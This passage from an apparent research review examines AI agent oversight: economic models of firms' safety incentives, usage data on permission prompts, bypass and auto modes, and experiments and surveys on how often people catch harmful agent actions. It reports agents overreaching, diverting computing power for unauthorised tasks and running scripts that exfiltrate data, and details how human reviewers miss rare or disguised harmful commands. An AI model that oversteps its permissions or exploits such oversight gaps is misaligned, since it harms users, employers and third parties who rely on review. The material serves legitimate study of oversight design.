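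Each competing firm spends more on safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. Fewer accidents mean lower costs, so a safer firm can expand, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The firm counts all the customers it wins as a gain, but some of them have only moved from one firm to another within the industry. If the accident rate is inversely proportional to the amount of safety training data, Tsoy's formulas imply that each of five firms selling fairly similar products (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical) would aim for about 1.9 times as much of this data as the industry would choose jointly.

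Adding competitors does not always make products safer. In the same model, more firms mean less profit for each, and each then aims for less safety. The benchmark is also low, since the safety level that is best for industry profits leaves out customers' interests. A second benchmark, "market welfare", includes what customers gain from the products but not the harm that accidents do to them. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that access to the AI model doesn't let one firm drive the others out.

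Tsoy disagrees with Catalini and colleagues mostly about who bears the cost of an accident. In Tsoy's model, firms bear a cost whenever an accident happens, so competition gives them a reason to avoid accidents. Firms have no such reason when their agents harm people who aren't customers and who may never learn which agent was responsible. A travel agency that loses bookings when its chatbot gives bad advice fits Tsoy's model, but one whose agent floods a hotel's booking system with failed requests is closer to the firm in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*.

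Even in Tsoy's account, the company that supplies the AI model has weaker incentives and may invest too little in safety, because the fees it negotiates with the competing firms give it only part of what its investment is worth to them. Safeguards such as automated review often come from the supplier, so this may matter more to users of AI agents than the result about competition.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) finds a similar weakness when an agent works inside a user's account on someone else's platform, such as an online shop. The user, the agent's provider and the platform each invest in making this work, then bargain over the proceeds. Agents also impose risks such as privacy leaks, fraud and extra load on the system, which fall as the provider invests more.

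The paper's Proposition 2 considers a rule that lets users send an agent into their accounts without the platform's permission. Under this rule, users and providers invest more because the platform can no longer shut the agent out after they have invested. But the model's bargaining rule gives the provider only one-third of the benefit of any reduction in risk, so it still has too little incentive to reduce risk unless liability, certification or payments between the parties make up the difference.

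Even one-third is probably too high. The model subtracts all harm, including harm to people who take no part in the bargaining, from the proceeds that the three parties divide. If a stranger bears the loss and cannot claim compensation, the provider may gain nothing by preventing it. The model also uses one number for the provider's investment in both usefulness and safety, so anything that encourages investment also makes the agent safer. Zhang and Xu note that they therefore cannot separate the two effects. A provider that could invest in speed and safety separately might spend all the extra money on speed.

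In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) argues that spending more on verification is not always enough to stop AI agents from diverting computing power. The paper models a whole economy in which firms own agents that may use this power for tasks their owners did not authorise. Diversion raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms together, and each firm ignores its own small contribution to that risk. Verification makes agents do more useful work, but when every firm verifies more, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable. In the model, agents care partly about profit, so some of them go back to diverting resources.

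Human welfare therefore may not improve if firms spend more on verification but keep the same AI capacity. It can improve if they all move a little of their spending from capacity to verification. This result depends on agents having their own aims and responding to wages, which does not describe a coding agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy. A firm that ran fewer agents and checked them better would also cause less harm from that kind of error, even if wages did not change.

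## Usage records: how often people approve, automate or switch off checks

Anthropic has published more than any other company about how users respond to permission prompts. It reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August, so the share they refused fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become more careless, but the model may also have improved and proposed fewer unwanted actions, or the mix of users still answering prompts may have changed as others moved to automated review. Anthropic did not explain in either report how it calculated these figures.

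### Why a high approval rate is hard to interpret

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for something harmful. A user who reads every prompt and refuses only the harmful ones approves 99.9%, and a user who never reads them approves 100%. Their usage records look almost identical, although only the first user blocks harmful actions. Real users refuse far more than one prompt in 1,000, presumably because agents often propose something harmless that the user doesn't want. A user could refuse 3% of prompts for that reason and still approve every harmful one.

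Actions that can't be undone are also rare. In an Anthropic study of agents at work, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, according to a summary in the newsletter Latent Space. A user who refused only those would approve more than 99% of calls. Irreversible actions probably make up a larger share of permission prompts, because routine actions such as reading files don't trigger a prompt.

Automated reviewers also approve nearly everything, even though they don't get tired. Anthropic ran auto mode on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's reviewer on requests from the company's own use of Codex. Gomes and McPeak give a figure for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

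| Reviewer | What it reviews | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users | Permission prompts | 3% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 0.4% |
| Codex's automated review | Requests to act outside the sandbox | 0.9% |
| Cursor's automated review | Actions that no allow-rule or sandbox covers | about 4% |

These figures are only roughly comparable because each product filters out a different share of routine actions before review, and OpenAI describes its sample as requests that users had approved. Even someone who read every prompt carefully might well approve 97% of them.

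A low refusal rate doesn't show that people review well either. Anthropic collected 52 real cases of overeager action from its employees' sessions, some because the employee had refused the action and others because someone flagged it afterwards. At least some of the refusals in a usage record are therefore people catching real overreach. Auto mode let 17% of the 52 cases through, or about nine.

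Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, thirteen times the rate for single permissions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users look at plans more closely, which is probably part of the explanation. Plans are also written in ordinary language and concern what the user wants, whereas a permission prompt often shows a command. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Someone who has left the choice of commands to the agent may have no opinion about any particular one.

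But plans also deserve rejection more often. A plan can be safe and still solve the wrong problem, and sending it back is easy because no work has started. Still, the contrast shows that users don't accept everything the agent proposes. To learn whether users overlook dangerous commands, researchers have to show them some, as one study did with 1,053 paid testers.

Browser warnings raised the same difficulty more than a decade earlier. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used records of more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, contradicting the common belief that people ignore all security warnings. They continued past a third of Firefox's certificate warnings and 70% of Chrome's. Firefox could remember accepted certificates, while Chrome repeated the warning, which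 may account for some of the difference.

The browsers showed malware and phishing warnings only for sites already under suspicion. Certificate warnings mostly concerned legitimate sites, as Herley had complained. Permission prompts are more like certificate warnings, because the type of action triggers them whether or not anything looks wrong. A high approval rate is therefore to be expected, even from attentive users.

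### Rules and modes that remove the prompt

The approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for Python or similar languages, which permit nearly as much.

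It's unclear what the 5% and 43% are percentages of. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are percentages of only the people who wrote a rule, about 24% of active users have a very broad one. Even at the lower estimate, that share of users has given up most of the protection that prompts offer for shell commands, perhaps without ever switching the prompts off.

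Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is hard to use because it combines a click that may cover one harmless test command with a mode that covers almost everything. The click also creates a standing rule that can outlast the user's reason for it, such as momentary impatience, although *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems avoid treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

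A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. The share of users who work this way may differ, because someone who opens ten sessions a day counts ten times as much as someone who opens one. The figure also combines sessions in sealed containers with sessions on laptops full of work passwords, so the choice to bypass could be mostly sensible or mostly reckless.

New Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Instead of approving each action in advance, they may be watching the agent and stepping in when it goes wrong.

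Independent records also suggest that users monitor their agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had chosen to log their work in public code repositories. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and corrected it or complained afterwards in 45.7%. They did so about as often in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code. However, a model did the labelling, and people who publish their session logs may be unusually engaged.

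When an agent edits files with a saved history, correcting its mistakes afterwards is a good substitute for approving its actions beforehand. Correction doesn't help once the agent has emailed a customer or deleted a colleague's data. A programmer who has learned from a hundred file edits that mistakes are easy to reverse may also skip approvals on a task where mistakes are hard to reverse.

### Records from other companies

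Anthropic is the only company that has published how often people approve prompts or how many sessions start in bypass mode. Its figures are for a coding agent, so they don't show how people treat an agent that shops or sends messages.

OpenAI's records cover its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. Automated review refused seven of them. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. The snapshot can't show how many of the 720 a person would have refused, and OpenAI gives no percentage for the "sizable minority" of staff who allowed every Python command.

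Cursor's figures also reflect the automated reviewer's behaviour more than the users'. Gomes and McPeak report that about 7% of chats under automated review are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked within their organisations, which indicates how strict settings can become.

The only evidence for GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, is a journalist's trial. In Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1 111 Autopilot Preview* (2026), the agent stopped for approval nine times in one test and 13 times in another under the default settings. Thirteen stops at five seconds each would take only about a minute. The larger burden was having to stay at the keyboard to approve routine steps, including every word count check.

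### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared the damage done under manual approval and under automated review. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The severity scale ran from 0, for a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7.

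Anthropic found harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Such harm was more common in manual sessions at every level of severity the company tested. Much of the harm at the upper end of the scale would fall on an employer or its customers, so the figures probably include a good deal of harm to people other than the user, although Anthropic doesn't count it separately.

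These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session, and they may not show which mode is safer overall. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual sessions, auto mode would have caused more serious harm per session despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't report how often the systems flagged each kind. Auto mode sessions may run longer, which would give the systems more to flag, but they may also get more work done, so harm per completed task would be a fairer measure.

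Users also chose which mode to work in. Among the Anthropic customers described in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, returns to manual review before the agent sends comments on a colleague's code. If many people do this, manual sessions include more of the high-risk work, and the comparison makes auto mode look safer than it is.

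Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from commands that nobody reviewed, because all allow-rules apply there, including the broadest ones, which auto mode disables. The 6.3% may therefore partly reflect those rules, rather than how badly people review the commands they see.

Grading by a model adds further doubt, because if the grader had the same blind spots as the model behind auto mode, it would miss the actions that auto mode had wrongly allowed. Random grading errors can't easily explain the gap between the two modes, since they would tend to narrow it.

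The comparison is moderate evidence that automated review does no worse than permission prompts as people use them in practice. Anthropic still recommends careful review of live systems, and the comparison offers much less support for replacing that. It also leaves out bypass mode, so there is no published harm rate for the quarter of interactive sessions that start with the prompts off.

### Whether fewer interruptions mean more output

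Users who drop prompts should benefit mainly by getting more work done. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Removing most of the prompts was bound to lengthen that time somewhat, and the increase doesn't show that users accomplish more.

Anthropic reports that, among customers on its team and enterprise plans, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for inclusion in a project). The company doesn't explain whether it compared them with other users or with their own earlier work. The figure isn't proof that auto mode caused the difference, because programmers with a heavy workload have the most to gain from an agent that runs unattended, and they may have been more productive to begin with.

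*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) provides stronger evidence on a different question, the effect of starting to use coding agents at all. The study covers Microsoft engineers who used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the week of January 5, 2026. It uses the output of engineers who never used either tool to estimate what these adopters would have produced without them. Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than estimated (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

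The method removes influences that affect everyone at Microsoft, such as holidays. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, they found no effect (a change of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%). This makes it less likely that the adopters were already pulling ahead. But the adopters had volunteered, and some may have taken up the tools just as their own projects became busier. A causal effect is plausible, though its size is uncertain.

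In a second analysis, Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared each engineer's weeks of heavy use with their own weeks without the tools. Output was 15% higher in weeks with three days of use and 50% higher in weeks with five or more. They treat this only as an association, because people may use an agent more in weeks when they have many small, easy changes to make.

The Microsoft result is similar to Anthropic's 25% but doesn't confirm it, because Microsoft's engineers gained a coding agent, while Anthropic's customers changed how they approved an agent's actions. The Microsoft study also doesn't separate engineers who kept the prompts from those who dropped them, so it can't show how much of the gain depended on working without interruption. One senior developer at Microsoft did describe how this could help. Each round with the agent took 10 to 15 minutes, which left time for meetings and for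 reviewing other people's work. A prompt two minutes into such a round could leave the agent idle until the developer came back.

The number of pull requests is also an imperfect measure of useful work, because splitting a change into smaller pieces raises the count and faster work may be worse. Baumann and colleagues found that code changes written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 detectable security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together. The agent-written sessions took a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 lines kept, compared with 5.5 for the joint sessions. The tasks may have differed, and writing code jointly isn't the same as reading permission prompts. Still, giving the agent more freedom doesn't always save time, and a security flaw can harm people who never used the agent.

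Even a small real gain in output could change the earlier calculation. In the worked example, reading every prompt prevented expected losses of $680 a year to the user and $3,400 a year to other people. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year at $60 an hour, a 0.6% gain in output would be worth more than the user's own losses, and a 3.5% gain would be worth more than both losses combined. Dropping the prompts would be worthwhile for society as well as for the user if it raised output by 5%.

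However, those percentages compare using approval prompts with using no check at all. Automated review removes most of the same interruptions, and Anthropic's 25% comes from people who use automated review, so the figure is a poor argument for bypass mode. An employee's extra output also goes largely to the employer, which would bear much of the damage from a serious mistake at work, so the employer has more reason than the employee to weigh the extra output against the possible damage.

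## Experiments: how well people review agent actions

Usage records don't show how many harmful actions people let through, so experimenters plant harmful actions and count how many the participants stop. The share stopped ranges from under 10% to about 75%, which is wide enough to change whether reading a prompt is worth the user's time.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

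The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed, so both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110. Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode's would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The worked example assumed that people catch the automated reviewer's misses as often as any other harmful action, so it overstated the benefit of the extra prompt.

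The testers also got worse over a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Turan's simulated reviewer started at 100% and never fell below 20%, so even its lowest rate was higher than the testers' early rate. But Anthropic doesn't report how many testers reached 50 prompts, or whether the timing of the dangerous command was random. People who click quickly see more prompts, so some of the decline may be due to them making up more of the testers late in a session.

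The most serious limitation is that the testers had nothing of their own at stake. A wrong approval couldn't delete their files or expose their passwords, so approving actions without checking them may have been rational for them in the narrow sense.

Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead, and clearly dangerous commands are probably easier for an automated reviewer to catch than the ambiguous overreach in real work. The company doesn't report how often harmless commands were wrongly blocked in this study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In ordinary use, though, auto mode refuses well under 1% of actions. The 75-point gap is too large for these problems to fully explain, but 13.6% could still be a poor estimate for people protecting their own work.

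### Rules that users write in advance

Instead of answering prompts, users can decide beforehand what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions to help with a budget.

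One group approved or denied every action. A second group had automated review, in which a model let 8 actions run and passed the other 10 to the participant. The third group first wrote four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approving each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
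|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including set-up | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules led to fewer prompts but did not reliably save time.

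The rules protected people poorly mainly because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaches that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Both private-information actions were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule, although they couldn't have known in advance which actions would come up.

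When people were prompted to approve an overreach, those who had written rules approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for those who reviewed every action. Some of this gap is a selection effect, because anyone who had chosen "never" saw no prompt. But selection can't explain why the people who wrote rules blocked less overreach in total. Writing rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

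With automated review, the model passed all seven overreaches to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If it had blocked every action it asked about, it would have stopped all of the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions, including booking the airport ride. Auto mode blocks risky actions itself, so Yan's 53.9% is weak evidence of how well auto mode would perform.

Approving an overreach isn't always a mistake. When asked about every action, 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many were probably glad of the help. Only 21% let it announce their trip publicly. But of the 35 people who wrote rules, 17 approved at least one kind of action they had said minutes earlier that the assistant should never take. They may have changed their minds or not been paying much attention.

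The money and messages were imaginary, and the study took about 11 minutes. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment. The original random sample showed a similar gap of 25 points between writing rules and approving each action, but only 16 people in it wrote rules. Participants felt equally in control under all three designs, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much protection they have.

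### What people catch when they are looking for threats

People review agent actions much better when they expect danger. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports on a public browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The data cover more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the game penalised both approving a threat and blocking a safe command.

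Players missed about a third of the threats. They missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases a whole disk, but 35.0% of commands that read files outside the project, including stored login credentials. The command they missed most often ran a script with the innocent name "analyze". Players approved this command 64.7% of the time, even though the agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside address.

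Some players did well only by blocking too much. Players caught every threat in 35.2% of runs, but they did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands in only 20.8% of runs. They blocked 45% of the time on one routine command that clears old build files. In real work, each such refusal would interrupt a useful task. The same person could play repeatedly, and people who seek out a game about agent security are probably more alert than most.

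The wording and layout of a prompt matter too. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless in isolation. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows what the file contains can see the problem.

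Each volunteer used one of four versions of the prompt. With a conventional short description, people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. The fourth version contained the same facts as the third but summed up the combined effect in a statement above the buttons. People using it approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, although the improvement over the third version could be due to chance.

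Decisions took longer with the better prompts, from a median of 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33 seconds with the fullest one. At the values in the worked example, the fullest prompt would raise the user's cost from 27 to 55 cents per action, while the private loss it prevents would rise only from 9 to 15 cents. The extra time would be worthwhile for society as a whole, but a better prompt can give users more reason to bypass it unless it appears only before risky actions.

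### Why the rates differ

| Experiment | Share of harmful actions | What participants expected | Harmful actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | A coding study | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving each action | 39% | To supervise a new assistant | 59.6% |
| Wauters | About 34% | A game about spotting threats | About 66% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | To review an agent's requests | 45.0% |

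One obvious difference is that harmful actions are rare. Psychologists have long known that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. In a simulated baggage search cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of trials as when they appeared in 50%.

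Trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. The effect extends beyond images to email. In the experiment in *Hacking The Human*, attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of messages than when they made up 5% or 20%. A better automatic filter makes the remaining attacks rarer, so people miss a larger share of them. The same applies to a user who serves as a backup to automated review.

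When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, and they give up searching sooner. Rarity has less effect on how well they can tell targets from other items. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

It is partly sensible to demand more evidence when harm is rare, but the evidence needed also depends on the size of the possible loss. Suppose, as before, that one action in 10,000 is harmful and would cost the user $2,000, and that wrongly blocking a harmless action wastes a minute, worth $1. The user should then refuse any action with more than about a 1-in-2,000 chance of being harmful. That threshold is only five times the starting chance, so fairly weak evidence is enough to justify refusing, and a clearly dangerous command is far above it. It can be rational to skip reading a prompt because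 harm is rare, but not to approve such a command after reading and understanding it.

Even a strong rarity effect probably doesn't account for all of the 86% that Anthropic's testers missed. Participants in search experiments know what to look for, whereas the testers had no reason to expect a dangerous command. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people who used agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Fewer than one in ten noticed anything wrong when the only warning was a general notice at the start. About a quarter did when an alert interrupted their work. They were reading an agent's answers, not approving commands, but the result suggests that many failures happen because people aren't looking for a problem.

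Ordinary use may also teach people not to look for harmful commands. Caruso and colleagues explain that the low-prevalence effect tends to be stronger when people learn after each decision whether they were right, because the feedback confirms how rare targets are. A user who approves a command and sees the work continue normally gets similar feedback. If the command leaked a password, the user may not find out for months, if ever.

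None of the four experiments in the table put participants' own property at risk, so they can't show how much higher stakes would help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people doing search tasks detected rare targets better when finding them earned a larger reward, but rarity still affected detection more than reward did. Users with valuable files at risk probably do better than 13.6%, though harmful actions are also likely to be much rarer in their work than one per session.

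Expertise helps in some settings. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the visible checks. Participants fixed these hidden faults in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Beginners fixed 16.7% and advanced programmers 57.1%, but those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In Li and colleagues' study, technical experts did no better than other people at noticing a compromised agent, perhaps because they concentrated on the quality of its work. Expertise evidently wasn't enough for Anthropic's participants either, who were professional testers. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* knew that the visible checks were incomplete, so they had a reason to use their skill.

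Longer-term evidence on approval fatigue comes from code review, where people judge an agent's finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient overall.

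Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. The agents received updates during the period that may have improved their code, and better code would also lead a careful reviewer to approve more and comment less. The reviewers' behaviour is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't prove it.

### Choice, habit or error

A bypass can be rational even if the user never calculated the burdens and risks, but calling it rational would be misleading if they had no influence on the user's choice. In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested whether people weigh burdens and risks when they know the risks.

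Researchers built a website that worked like a bank account and paid participants whatever remained in it after five days, up to $5. A program "hacked" accounts at random and emptied them. Each participant knew their chance of being hacked, which was 1%, 20% or 50%. They could turn on two-factor authentication, which required typing in a code from a text message at every login and prevented either 50% or 90% of hacks. The researchers counted a choice as optimal if the protection was worth more than the time it took. They valued time at $4.97 an hour.

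Of the 125 people who completed the first round, 48% chose optimally. In a second round with newly assigned risks, 58% of the remaining 107 did.

| Risk in the game | Optimal choice | Chose optimally, round 1 | Chose optimally, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Leave protection off | 33% | 46% |
| Medium | Depends on the case | 48% | 58% |
| Highest | Turn protection on | 63% | 75% |

Protection was worth 2.5 cents when the risk was lowest and it stopped half of all hacks, and $2.25 when the risk was highest and it stopped 90%. Yet judging from the table, about as many people turned protection on at the lowest risk (67%) as at the highest (63%) in the first round. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statistical model, in which a higher stated risk made people more likely to turn it on. The second round gives clearer evidence that people responded to risk, because 54% turned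 protection on at the lowest risk and 75% did at the highest.

Habit had a stronger influence. A participant's first choice best predicted the second, explaining about 35% of the variation by itself, even though the risk had been reassigned. People whose logins had taken longer were slightly less likely to choose the protection again, so they took the effort into account. Participants were also more willing to protect $5 they already had than money they had yet to earn.

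Redmiles and colleagues describe their participants as boundedly rational, meaning that they take some costs and risks into account but not all of them. Participants both skipped worthwhile precautions and took ones that were not worth the time. Most participants at the lowest risk accepted such a precaution, although Herley expected people to refuse them. Some of these participants may have disliked risk, which the test for an optimal choice does not account for.

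Users of AI agents have a harder decision because a permission prompt doesn't show the chance of harm, the likely loss or how often the user notices harmful actions. If only about half of people choose well when they know the odds, there is little reason to assume that a particular user has judged the odds correctly without that information. A user may still make the right choice by luck or habit.

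The confidence ratings in Dissanayake and colleagues' study help distinguish deliberate shortcuts from errors, because someone who knowingly skips a check should be less sure of the result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the hidden fault and rated their confidence, they rated it at least 4 out of 5. They had some idea that they had checked less, since they rated their thoroughness at 3.49 on average when they missed a fault and 4.14 when they caught one. But they didn't become much less confident, which is closer to misjudging the risk than to accepting it.

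Participants' caution also seemed to fade quickly. They fixed half of the hidden faults in tasks that came right after a visible agent failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Eleven faults is a small sample, and the tasks varied in difficulty. But one success is weak evidence that an agent has become reliable, so a drop that large would be hard to justify if it is real.

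## Interviews and surveys: the reasons users give

Experimenters can count the harmful actions that people let through, but they usually have to ask people why. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, by another team, reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers about the work they hand to coding agents and the actions they approve.

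### What people allow and what they refuse

The 107 practitioners said which requests they were more or less likely to grant than others, and which they would never grant.

| Request or condition | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Agent runs in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Access has clear limits | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
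| User trusts the tool or its vendor | More likely to grant | 57.0% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Request doesn't match the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Sensitive data | Never grant | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Never grant | 58.9% |
| Full administrator control | Never grant | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | Never grant | 23.4% |

Most of these preferences would limit the damage from a bad action, but read-only access is riskier than the near-unanimous answer implies. An agent that can read a file of passwords can leak them without changing anything on the computer, and players in Wauters's game often missed commands of this kind. The practitioners' answers are consistent with each other only if their agents can't read sensitive files.

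Fewer people rule out letting an agent delete files than rule out giving it administrator control, perhaps because they can often restore a deleted file. One interviewee asks the agent why it wants to delete something, prefers to delete things by hand, and keeps backups. The researchers conclude that people consider both the type of action and whether they can undo it, but they give no survey percentage for reversibility.

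The developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* said in their own words what would make them grant an agent more autonomy. More reliable work came up in 66% of the 175 usable answers, a clearer view of what the agent does in 35%, firmer limits in 34%, and ways to undo or contain mistakes in 19%.

### What changes how closely people look

Of the practitioners, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Most use their limited attention sensibly, looking harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%), and supervising the agent more closely when the task is important or risky (70.1%).

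Trust has the opposite effect. About a third (31.8%) supervise an agent less once it has performed reliably, and a similar share say they have become less careful about requests over time. A good record is evidence of safety, but only weak evidence about rare harm. An agent that does something harmful once in 1,000 actions has a 90% chance of completing 100 actions without incident, compared with 99% for an agent ten times as safe. One interviewee "stopped caring" simply because the requests looked alike.

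Some interviewees said they check the agent's work less when facing a deadline. One person with three hours to deliver said "I'm not going to read anything" and would only test the result before shipping it. Another often approves requests without much thought when rushing to finish. In the closest survey result, 42.1% said they sometimes skip or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning, but that figure combines lack of time with fatigue and information overload.

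A deadline makes each second more valuable, but in the worked example, where a user sees 100 prompts in an eight-hour day, skipping the prompts for three hours would save only about three minutes of reading. Skipping the review of the finished code saves much more time, and it leaves the employer and the people who use the software to deal with any faults.

Pressure at work also affects that review. Half of the 203 developers agreed that they sometimes approve agent-written code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others. One wrote that "we are very pressured to use" agents even though the extra code created more work.

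Agreement was also somewhat more common among developers who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other things, or to handle approval requests and other interruptions. The researchers hypothesize, for later studies to test, that demanding supervision leads developers to approve code they don't fully understand, rather than the reverse. If they are right, needless approval requests also weaken the later review of the code.

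The evidence for this is thin so far. The two correlations were 0.24 and 0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and the other eight supervision activities showed no reliable link. The reverse is also plausible, since unread code that piles up makes each later change harder to supervise. An experiment that varied the number of prompts could distinguish between the two explanations.

### Care with code and care with actions

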